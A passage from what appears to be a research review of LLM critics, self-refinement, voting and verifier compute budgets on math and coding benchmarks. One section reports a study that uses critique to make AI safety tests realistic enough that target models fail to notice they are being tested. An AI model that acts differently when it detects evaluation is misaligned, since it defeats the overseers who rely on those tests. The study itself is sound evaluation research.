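Every critic raised accuracy on both benchmarks, and the 70B critic came close to GPT-4-Turbo. But every critic also made a much larger share of correct answers wrong on MATH than on GSM8K. The 8B critic still raised accuracy on MATH only because the solver had few correct answers to lose. Its break-even accuracy is about 30% on MATH, against about 76% on GSM8K, so if it corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates, it would harm any solver that already got more than about 30% of MATH right. Most models since 2024 do far better than that.

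On MATH, the 8B critic also helped the solver slightly less than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, although its verdicts were right far more often and its fix rate was higher. The inferred break rates explain the difference. Per 100 questions, the 8B critic fixed about 13 answers and broke about 6, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed about 12 and broke fewer than 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably the more lenient critic. Its verdicts were right only 51.3% of the time and 83% of the solutions were wrong, so it must have approved at least 38% of the wrong ones.

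The detection scores on MATH look better than they are. About 83% of the solver's solutions were wrong, so a critic that always answered "wrong" would reach about 83% detection accuracy but be useless for choosing which solutions to revise. Both trained critics scored below that, the 70B critic only slightly. Detection accuracy is of little use for judging a critic unless it is reported separately for correct and wrong solutions, and the study doesn't do this. On GSM8K, where the solver was right about half the time, giving the same verdict every time would score no more than 55%, and all five critics did better.

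Even so, the critiques seem to have led to fixes for only a minority of the errors they caught. If the study measured detection on these same solutions, at most 17 of the 8B critic's 76 correct verdicts per 100 MATH questions were approvals of correct solutions, and at least 58 were rejections of wrong ones. Only about 13 wrong solutions became correct, so at least three quarters of the errors the critic caught stayed uncorrected. For GPT-4o, the share is at least 62%. Either the critics gave poor advice or the solver couldn't use it.

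### When the solver doesn't use good advice

Separating these explanations requires an experiment in which the advice is known to be good. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer to each question and, for the harder sets, a full worked solution. The critic had to identify the wrong steps without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models, the largest of which was Llama 4 Maverick.

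Each solver had up to ten rounds, and its prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Only wrong answers went to the critic, so the break rate was zero by design and the experiment measured only the fix rate. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a ceiling, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The ceiling was below 100% where the feedback was faulty.

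No solver reached the ceiling on any of the nine tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA gives four options per question, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. On multiple-choice tasks, however, the solvers often kept choosing the same one or two options.

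The details of the feedback did matter. With full feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when the feedback said only that the answer was wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a correct verdict without an explanation helped only a little. When five models were told only whether their first answer was right, their accuracy was between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than with ordinary self-reflection.

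Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong. o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to a failure to follow clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and the version of the model. Human annotators agreed with its labels in 96% of the cases they checked. The 100% figure comes from AIME and covers only a handful of questions, because the competition has 30 a year.

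The term "resistance" may be too strong for some of these failures, since a solver that understands a correction but can't carry it out looks the same as one that resists it. On a task that applied hexadecimal rules to five-digit multiplication, no solver got above 20% after ten rounds, and lack of skill seems a likelier cause than resistance. The ban on revealing answers also made some feedback vague. In one example, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Green Revolution. The critic objected to tying the revolution to "one widely known crop" and recommended a look at the timeline, but the solver named wheat again.

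Neither the solver's confidence in its first answer, its likely familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which answers would stay wrong, and the questions that models kept getting wrong differed from model to model. Raising the temperature from round to round helped little. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding those the solver had already tried helped more, but accuracy still stayed below the ceiling.

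Newer models have the same trouble to varying degrees. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 842 revisions on coding, instruction-following and domain-knowledge tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 44% of the revisions addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. On the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the failed program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program.

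One example shows a subtler failure. GPT-5.2 was instructed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline other topics, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that the model should have declined. In each of its four revisions, GPT-5.2 argued the point again and changed only the side job it recommended. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and passed on its fourth attempt.

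A revision can also address every point in the feedback and still fail because it breaks a requirement that the earlier version met. Yen and colleagues found this mostly on tasks with many separate requirements. The break rate doesn't count this damage, since the answer was wrong both before and after the revision.

Copying may explain part of the problem in small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies agents that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models tested became more likely to repeat the call exactly. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they repeated the failed call in full on 19% of the items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the text, regardless of the error message's content. Every revision prompt in the critic literature also contains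 the old solution, so models could copy it in a similar way, but none of these studies tested this on mathematical critiques.

The size of the solver also matters. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of real user complaints that a small model resolved from 26% to 53%, and from 70% to 89% for a large one. The small model gained more but still left almost half unresolved. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026), a 32B model used a correct critique well, but a 0.6B model introduced new errors when given the same critique. Changing the size of the critic affected the final results less than changing the size of the solver or the reviser, so some of the money spent on a better critic might improve results more if spent on the reviser.

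Good advice in these experiments usually came from a critic with privileged information. Without it, the picture can be much worse. On a domain-knowledge benchmark, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements that a first attempt had failed were met in the best later attempt:

| What the solver received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| Notice that the attempt had failed | 34.4% |
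| Critique by a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Critique by a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

The critic without the criteria added nothing to fresh attempts. Some of those criteria are hard to guess, such as one requiring that a refusal give a particular reason. The result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where a critic can find an error by checking the steps. But it means that experiments in which the critic has the criteria can greatly overstate what the same model would achieve at inference.

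### When the solver gives way to bad advice

A solver that follows every critique will abandon correct answers when the critic objects to them. Many models make this mistake. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *ReCrit* that even Qwen3-Max's accuracy on a biology benchmark fell from 51.2% to 48.8% after criticism. The model corrected wrong answers on 4.7% of all questions but changed correct answers to wrong ones on 7.0%, which is about one in seven of the questions it had initially answered correctly.

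Xu and colleagues trained solvers to handle criticism better. The solver answers a scientific question, receives a comment on its answer and answers again. The comments are templates that oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask the solver to check it, and they contain no information about the question. Since the tone of a comment is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the solver can't succeed by learning to change its answer whenever a comment opposes it.

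The reward depends on what happened between the two answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 |

A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct would be the same for the first two rows, and the same for the last two. Under the scheme in the table, the solver gets 1.6 less for breaking a correct answer than for keeping it, and 1.1 less for failing to repair a wrong answer than for repairing it. The small penalty for staying wrong gives the solver some reason to attempt a repair. When Xu and colleagues raised that penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the solver changed more answers without enough reason and corrected fewer.

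Averaged over benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on answers revised after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49%. GRPO with a reward for the final answer reached only 40.54%. The gain came from the second turn, since the accuracy of first answers fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.9%. The net effect of the second turn, measured as wrong answers corrected minus correct answers made wrong, rose from −1.1 to +13.6 points.

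Before training, the 4B model corrected 0.3% of all questions and broke 1.4%, so its revisions almost never affected the score. After training, it corrected 19.1% and broke 5.5%. The share of initially wrong answers that it corrected rose from below 1% to about 31%, while the share of initially correct answers that it broke rose from about 4% to 15%. This model's main problem had been too few useful revisions. Training increased them, but also made the model replace more correct answers with wrong ones.

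Part of this comes from a "finalization module" that Xu and colleagues add at the end, a model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. For the 9B model, training alone raised accuracy after criticism from 45.4% to 53.0%. It increased wrong answers corrected from 2.8% to 8.1% of questions and reduced correct answers made wrong from 2.7% to 1.7%, as the reward was meant to do. Adding the module raised accuracy to 55.6%, but correct answers were then made wrong on 4.6% of questions.

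These experiments test how a solver reacts to empty criticism. A real critic's false alarm includes a specific, plausible argument that a particular step is wrong, which may be harder to resist. Xu and colleagues' results also depend entirely on the solver rechecking its own work, because the comments gave it no other information to use.

The wording of the request can change how many wrong answers a model fixes and how many right answers it breaks. Zhang tried five revision instructions on eleven models, starting from the same first answers each time. All five lowered average accuracy on BoolQ. The neutral instruction did the least harm, and stronger pressure to switch answers increased the breaks more than the fixes.

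Another defence is to decide in advance which answers to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to make that choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. The approach failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, where revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7% and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory. A critic's verdict serves the same purpose as the classifier, with the advantage that the critic has read the reasoning and can explain its objection.

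### A separate critic or a solver that corrects itself

A separate critic would matter less if a solver could learn to revise solutions without one, which Xi and colleagues also tested. They deleted the critiques from their example revisions and trained Llama-3-8B to write a better solution from only the question and the old solution. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of the solver that used the trained 8B critic.

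| Method | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, revised | MATH, first answer | MATH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 8B critic | 54.8 | 63.3 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Trained self-correction | 54.2 | 60.1 | 18.1 | 24.2 |

The critic was 3.2 points ahead of self-correction on GSM8K. On MATH, the harder benchmark, the two scored about the same, although self-correction started about a point higher and so gained a little less. This doesn't fit the claim that critics help most on hard questions. It also means that most of the improvement over a single attempt didn't need a critic. Self-correction takes one fewer call and doesn't need a second model or critiques by GPT-4o.

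In a further experiment in the same study, Xi and colleagues trained on MATH alone, and the solver reached 27.2% with a critic and 21.1% with self-correction. Removing the GSM8K data raised the score with a critic by about three points and lowered the score with self-correction by about as much. The study doesn't explain why. Because the gap changed from 0.1 to 6.1 points with the training mix, neither figure is a safe estimate of the benefit of a separate critic of the solver's own size for a single answer.

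Stronger critics had a clearer advantage. The solver reached 33.9% on MATH with the 70B critic and 40.0% with GPT-4o as the critic, far above self-correction in either experiment. But a developer who can run those models could also ask them to solve the problem directly, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

Writing a critique can help even without a second model. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a model that critiqued its own solution in writing before revising it did better in most settings than one that revised directly. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, and from 44.9% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OlympiadBench. These modest gains come from the critique as a step in the reasoning, so they aren't evidence that a separate critic helps.

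For a single answer, a separate critic is worth the extra compute only if it judges solutions better than the solver can, and the 8B critic's results on MATH offer little evidence that it does. Xi and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from sampling many chains per question and taking a vote.

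## Voting, best-of selection and the inference budget

A critic that barely improves a single answer can improve a vote much more, because a small change in how often each answer appears can change the winner. A critic can also pick among finished attempts without revising them. Both uses multiply the number of model calls, so a fair test must compare them with using all the same computation for fresh attempts.

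### How revision changes a vote

Majority voting fails when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Xi and colleagues describe a typical failure, in which the right answer has 40% of the samples and one particular wrong answer has 45%. If the other 15% are scattered over many different answers, drawing more samples makes the vote less accurate. The right answer still wins by luck about 29% of the time with 100 samples, but only about 4% of the time with 1,000.

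Now suppose that every sample goes through critique and revision, with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 10%. Out of 100 samples, 4 of the 40 right ones become wrong and 12 of the 60 wrong ones become right. That leaves 48 right samples, so the accuracy of a single answer to this question rises by only eight points. The frequent wrong answer drops from 45 samples to 36, or to 40 if all four newly wrong samples give that answer. Even in that worst case, a vote over 100 samples picks the right answer about 80% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 picks it more than 99% of the time.

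The critic can change which answer wins the vote even if it never leads the solver to correct a wrong solution. If a wrong answer leads the right one by 45% to 40%, and the solver abandons it slightly more than one time in nine for scattered new answers, its share drops below 40% and the right answer wins. False alarms can do harm in the same way. If the right answer leads by 45% to 40%, it loses that lead when false alarms make the solver abandon one in nine correct solutions.

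Xi and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each test question, with and without their critic, and recorded how often the right answer appeared and whether it won the vote. With the critic, the right answer appeared more often overall, and fewer questions had a right answer that was common but lost the vote.

Xi and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of voting, maj@k, against the number of samples. Accuracy soon levelled off without a critic. Adding one raised it by 12.4 points on GSM8K and 14.8 points on MATH for what they count as the same computation. Their controls gave plain voting two and three times as many samples, and tripling the samples matches the three calls in a chain. The extra samples made little difference, as expected from the example above, because they only make the model's most likely answer more certain to win.

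The controls equalise the number of inference calls, but not the training. The critic learned from 76,000 critiques by GPT-4o, while plain voting had no comparable help from a stronger model. The solver that Xi and colleagues trained to correct itself is a closer comparison, because it learned from the same example revisions. The table gives percentage accuracy for one answer and for a vote of five.

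| Method | Calls for five votes | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 5 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 17.2 | 15.6 |
| Self-correction | 10 | 60.1 | 67.2 | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Separate 8B critic | 15 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 24.3 | 30.7 |

The study's text gives the critic's gain in the GSM8K vote as 10.9 points, but the figures in its table differ by 20.9. On MATH, the critic's lead over self-correction grows from 0.1 points for one answer to 4.6 for a vote, so voting reveals a benefit that barely shows in single answers. But the critic also used 50% more calls than self-correction.

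The experiment with training on MATH alone allows a better comparison. Five chains with the critic took 15 calls and reached 32.2%, while ten self-corrected answers took 20 calls and reached 30.9%. The critic led with fewer calls, but by only 1.3 points, compared with 11.7 points when both methods had five votes.

### The critic as a scorer

Best-of-N selection uses the critic's verdict instead of a vote. It can select a right answer that appears only once among many attempts, which voting can't do. But if the verdict is only "correct" or "incorrect", several attempts will often tie. Developers can get a finer score from the probability that the critic assigns to the word "Yes", or by sampling several critiques of the same solution and averaging their verdicts.

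Models trained for this job are known as generative verifiers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, trained theirs much as Xi and colleagues trained their critic. GPT-4o wrote checks of sampled solutions with the correct solution in view, and the team kept the checks whose verdicts matched the answer key. At inference, a small model trained on these checks writes V of its own for each solution, and the solution's score is

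r̄ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_V) / V,

where each r is the probability of "Yes" after one check. The solution with the highest average wins. The solver never reads the checks, so their explanations matter only if they lead to a better verdict.

A critic trained to give advice can also score answers. CTRL's critiques contain an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and revision stops once the verdict is "correct". Xie and colleagues tested this critic on JudgeBench, where it had to pick the better of two GPT-4o answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the critic was trained only on programming. In a knockout tournament among eight answers, a single right answer would have to win three comparisons. At the critic's JudgeBench accuracy, it would do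 so only about 27% of the time, assuming independent errors, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

### Why false positives limit selection

Suppose a solver keeps trying until the critic approves a solution. On one question, let p be the solver's chance of being right, α the chance that the critic approves a right solution and β the chance that it approves a wrong one. The approved solution is then right with probability

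pα / [pα + (1 − p)β].

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the critic approves some solution, but they don't make that solution more likely to be correct. With a critic that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions (α = 0.9, β = 0.1), the approved answer is right 86% of the time if p is 0.4, 50% of the time if p is 0.1, and 8% of the time if p is 0.01.

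Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming tasks. The benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP come with few tests, and later versions add many more. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the larger sets to check whether those programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

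Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, passing programs were wrong so often that even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o.

The share of false positives also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt at a given task is as good as the last. This is because models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the tasks that remain, a wrong program is more likely to pass than a right one.

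Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong programs, scoring a right program 1, a wrong one −c, and giving up 0. Accepting a program beats giving up, on average, only if its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the analysis, even though extra attempts were not penalized. False positives rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no explanation for the difference.

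In mathematics, too, part of the apparent gain from extra samples comes from solutions that a careful reader would reject. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic grading gave higher scores than human grading at every number of samples, and that the gap was wider on harder benchmarks.

Unlike a fixed set of tests, a critic can give different verdicts when it reads the same solution several times. Averaging the verdicts removes random mistakes but not shared ones. If every critic has a 60% chance of approving a particular wrong solution, a majority of three approves it 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of this effect when judges share blind spots.

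The same paper reports that stronger solvers produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often. This can be reconciled with Stroebl and colleagues' result if "more often" refers to the share of wrong outputs that pass. Suppose a weak solver is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong one is right 80% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass. If all right answers pass, 29% of the weak solver's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 7% of the strong one's, because the strong solver makes far fewer errors. Either way, a critic's error rates measured with one solver don't carry over to another.

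### Solving more or checking more

Checking takes computation that could go into more attempts. Singhi and colleagues measure the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2 and wrote up to 32 checks, so a solution with its checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any. Scoring four attempts this way cost as much as a vote over 260.

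Earlier comparisons had ignored the computation used by the verifier's checks. When only the number of solutions was counted, the verifier beat voting and matched its accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. When the checks were counted too, voting was better at most practical budgets. Voting's accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions, and the verifier pulled ahead only beyond that point. The table shows how much computation selection by the verifier needed, as a multiple of what voting used to reach its best result.

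| Model | Task | To match voting | To beat voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× for 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

The result isn't confined to models that never check their own work, since it also holds for QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers. For the 8B model, the fine-tuned verifier matched a prompted one's accuracy with as little as a sixteenth of the computation, so better critics could move the crossover to a lower budget.

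Beyond the crossover, the best number of solutions grew with the budget C roughly as C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. A budget ten times larger should therefore go into about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. A small set of solutions may not contain a right answer, and the verifier may fail to recognise one if it makes only a few checks.

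These results apply to critics used only as scorers, which can't select an answer that no attempt contains. A critique can lead the solver to a new answer, so revision might be worthwhile at a budget where checking alone isn't. It still has to beat the same baseline, a vote over as many samples as the budget allows.

### What a chain really costs

Counting a chain as three fresh attempts, one for each call, gives the lowest reasonable estimate of the inference budget it uses. Suppose the solution, the critique and the revision are each T tokens long and the question is short. The models write 3T tokens. They also read 3T, because the critic reads the solution and the solver reads both the solution and the critique. If reading a token takes as much computation as writing one, a chain uses about as much computation as six fresh attempts. Commercial providers usually charge less for reading,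 so the price of a chain falls between that of three and six attempts. A critique twice as long as the solution raises this range to four to eight attempts.

A larger critic also uses more compute per token, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so one critique by a 70B model takes about as much compute as nine solutions of the same length by an 8B model. With two calls to the solver, the chain uses about as much compute as eleven attempts, not counting the tokens the models read. The strong single-answer results of Xi and colleagues' 70B critic should therefore be compared with a vote over at least eleven samples from the solver.

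The average chain takes fewer calls if the solver revises only the solutions that the critic rejects. It then takes two calls plus the share rejected, or 2.5 calls when the critic rejects half. Chains also take longer to finish, because the three calls in a full chain have to run one after another, while fresh attempts can all run at once.

The right unit for measuring the inference budget depends on the task. *UniT* (2026) compares step-by-step refinement with best-of-N for models that generate and edit images, and counts only the images. By this measure, refinement does better on every task. The count leaves out the model that checks the images during refinement and the one that scores them in best-of-N. Leaving these out is more defensible for images than for mathematics, because generating an image takes most of the time, whereas a critique of a proof can be longer than the proof.

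Measuring the inference budget in dollars lets researchers compare many calls to a cheap model with one call to an expensive model. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), researchers have made this comparison only in narrow settings, and not in dollars or across domains. They also need to test a weak solver with a strong critic in the same way.

### Eight attempts and four rounds of revision

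*Refining Over Resampling*, from August 2026, shows how much counting model calls can matter. Its method samples eight solutions, revises each over four rounds and then takes a majority vote. Each round uses three calls to the same model, which continues or rewrites the solution, criticises the result and then corrects it. The method therefore makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, while the plain vote in the paper's main comparison makes 8.

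The method beat the plain vote on average for all four models tested. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 79.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 and from 39.5% to 47.2% on OlympiadBench. The paper acknowledges that this comparison holds the number of initial samples equal, but not the computation. A fair comparison would be with a plain vote over at least 104 samples. The paper argues that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning, which is a reason to expect such a vote to do badly, but it doesn't report results for one.

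The call count probably understates the difference. The paper reports how much more computation its method used than each alternative, in teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). If eight samples take eight times as much computation as one, these figures imply that the method used between 21 and 34 times the computation of the plain vote for three of the models, but only about six times for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

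The paper also tested best-of-N selection, in which a separate reward model scored the same eight samples. The next table shows what each method added to the plain vote, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The reward model's figure was calculated by subtracting the paper's published differences.

| Model | Plain vote | Reward model picks from eight | Four rounds of revision, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
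| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | +3.2 points for 590 teraFLOPs | +5.6 points for 2,624 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | +1.7 points for 99 | +12.5 points for 728 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | +3.1 points for 89 | +7.4 points for 2,184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | +2.9 points for 125 | +4.5 points for 3,257 |

For three of the models, the reward model achieved a good part of revision's gain with a fraction of the computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, revision used 26 times as much extra computation as the reward model and gained 1.6 points more. Revision roughly matched the reward model's gain per unit of computation only for the 1.5B model, where revision's total gain was also far larger.

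Most of that gain came without critiques. On MATH500, rewriting and correction without an explicit critique raised the 1.5B model's score from 29.4% to 55.6%, and the critique added only 2.4 points. A 26-point gain without critiques suggests that many first attempts were unfinished or badly formatted, although the paper doesn't test this. The 7B model's score rose from 79.0% to 80.4% without a critique, and the critique added 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500.

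The ablation also compares unequal amounts of computation. Removing the critique cuts each round from three calls to two, and the total from 104 to 72. The 1.2-point gain from critiques therefore came with 44% more calls, and the experiment can't show whether three or four additional samples, revised without critiques, would have done as well.

Fewer rounds of revision may be enough. On the 40 questions of AMC, another American competition, Ministral-8B with eight samples scored 45.0% after two rounds, which takes 56 calls, and 42.5% after four rounds, which takes 48 more. The difference is one question, so it doesn't show that two rounds are better, but there is no sign that the extra calls helped.

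The paper's worked example is a geometry problem with the answer 28°. One of the eight solutions has the right answer before and after every round. In the second round, the critique disputes its reasoning and proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make x negative. The corrected solution doesn't use the equation and again reaches 28°, but it treats the wrong pair of angles in an isosceles triangle as equal. The paper presents this as a successful intervention. Another solution has the right answer in the second and third rounds but a wrong one in the fourth. Five of the eight final answers are 28° and the three wrong ones all differ, so 28° wins the vote easily.

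That scattering helps explain why, for some models and rounds, the accuracy of the vote went up even though the correction step broke more individual solutions than it fixed. A vote can still be right when many solutions are broken, as long as they don't agree on the same wrong answer.

### In parallel or in sequence

A critique budget can be used in parallel or in sequence. In the parallel setup, the solver writes several independent solutions, and each gets one critique and one revision. In the sequential setup, the solver writes one solution, which goes through repeated rounds of critique and revision, each building on the previous version. Xi and colleagues compared the two setups in three ways.

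Parallel chains did slightly better than sequences on pass@k, which measures whether any of the answers is right, probably because each chain begins with a new idea while a sequence is committed to its first. Returning only the last answer of a sequence was generally the weakest method, since a late revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Voting over all the answers in a sequence avoids much of that loss. It did worse than voting over parallel chains when k was small but better when k was large, especially on MATH.

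If k counts revisions in both cases, the late advantage of the sequence is larger than it looks, because k parallel chains take 3k calls, while a sequence with k revisions needs only one original solution and takes 2k + 1. For k = 10, the chains take 30 calls and the sequence takes 21. To keep the prompts short, Xi and colleagues also included only the latest version in the sequence's prompts, so nothing in them stopped the solver from returning to an answer it had already abandoned.

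The number of revisions worth running depends on the critic's break rate, which is how often its feedback leads the solver to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. With CTRL's critic, the pass rate on CodeContests rose from 11.8% after one revision to 14.2% after two, 15.2% after three and 16.2% after five. The solver started with few correct programs on that benchmark, so revision could break only a few. On MBPP+, where the solver started at 77.8%, the pass rate was 78.8% after one revision and 78.7% after five. With GPT-4o as the critic for the same solver, it fell to 74.6% after five revisions.

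Xie and colleagues compare this kind of sequence with independent sampling only in a simulation. With a strong critic, the sequence does much better there for the same number of attempts. But every attempt after the first also needs a critique, so ten attempts in sequence take 19 calls.

Long sequences can also get stuck among similar answers. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) ran three methods with three open models on olympiad mathematics and reasoning games. One method was self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. The researchers grouped similar answers and looked for attractors, which are groups that a sequence rarely leaves once it has entered. Averaged over all 27 combinations, 53.8% of sequences had reached an attractor within the first four steps. For self-refinement, the figure ranged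 from 27% to 71%.

Getting stuck on an answer is good if the answer is right. By comparing pairs of sequences on the same question, Rance and colleagues showed that at least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong even though the same model could reach a right answer. The true share may be higher, since the method misses questions on which both sequences got stuck on wrong answers. With the strongest model alone, sequences of 60 answers didn't consistently solve more questions than 60 independent attempts, when a question counted as solved if any answer in the sequence was right.

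Switching at random between GPT-OSS-120B and two much weaker models from call to call cut the share of sequences stuck by the fourth step by 21 percentage points on average. The mixed sequences also found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the questions than parallel sampling from the same three models. These results fit the idea that it helps if the critic and solver have different blind spots, but they don't test it directly, because the switching affected the solver as well as the critic.

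Models also find correct answers more easily than they keep them. The mixture abandoned correct answers more often too, and GPT-OSS-120B alone had higher final accuracy. Moving gradually from the mixture to the strongest model raised final accuracy by just over two points on two of the benchmarks, when used with a method that combines several earlier answers at each step.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests frontier models, which Rance and colleagues did not do, and uses a task with no answer key. It studies safety tests in which one model, the auditor, plays out a made-up situation to see how a target model behaves. Targets often notice that the situation is a test. To make it more convincing, a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's moves before the auditor makes it. The auditor revises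 the move, and another copy of the target chooses the more realistic of the two versions.

When the test used four candidate moves with two rounds of critique each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it more realistic than a genuine conversation in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target, the rate was 23%, up from 14%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were harder to convince, and their rates rose by five points each, to 7% and 6%. In trials with Sonnet 4.6, adding rounds of critique gave the largest gains, while adding candidates without critique barely helped.

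This study did include a control with a similar budget. The auditor got 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation, and the researchers picked the most realistic branch. For Sonnet 4.6, that branch reached 18%, compared with 28% for critique and revision on the same subset of tests. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was no more realistic than an ordinary test, within the margin of error. However, the control's most alarming branch contained more misbehaviour than the tests refined by critique.

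The result is some of the best evidence that, with strong models, critique can beat extra attempts with the same inference budget. But the measure favours critique, because copies of the same model wrote the critiques, chose the winners and judged the final realism. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what that model tends to rate highly. Mathematics problems avoid this because their answers don't depend on the critic's opinion.

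With more rounds of critique, the auditor also followed its original instructions less closely, and the tests drifted from their purpose. The drop was steepest with GPT-5.5, which took the test's goal into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic, with GPT-5.5 still the target and judge, the auditor followed its instructions more closely again.

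## Whether critics help most on hard questions

A critic that raises the average score only slightly could still be worth running if it helps solve questions that no other method does. Xi and colleagues claim that critics help mainly on hard questions. They and several later groups tested parts of that claim with the weights of both the critic and the reasoning model fixed.

### Gains by difficulty level

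To measure difficulty, Xi and colleagues had the solver answer each question 100 times and sorted the questions into five levels by the number of correct answers. On both GSM8K and MATH, the critic made a large difference on the harder questions but little on the easiest, which the solver could already answer correctly alone.

A hundred samples are enough to sort questions reliably by difficulty, but the difficulty levels apply only to this solver. A question that an 8B model from 2024 cannot solve may be easy for GPT-4o.

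The pattern was stronger on the training questions than on the test questions, and Xi and colleagues took this as a reason to use critics in training. But the critic was trained on critiques of those same questions, at least some of which state the correct answer. Some of its feedback to the solver may have been memorized, so the test questions are the safer evidence.

In another experiment, Xi and colleagues paired a 3B critic with Qwen2.5 solvers of 1.5B to 14B parameters. The gain from the critic shrank to almost nothing on GSM8K as the solvers grew, but it remained large on MATH even for the 14B solver.

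### How much follows from arithmetic

Some of this would happen even if the critic were no better on hard questions than on easy ones. By the break-even formula, one round of critique and revision changes accuracy by

(1 − a)f − ab = f − a(f + b).

If the fix rate f and the break rate b are the same at every level, the gain falls steadily as the solver's accuracy a rises. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, five levels of difficulty would look like this:

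| Solver's accuracy without the critic | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after one round, in points | +26 | +18 | +10 | +2 | −6 |

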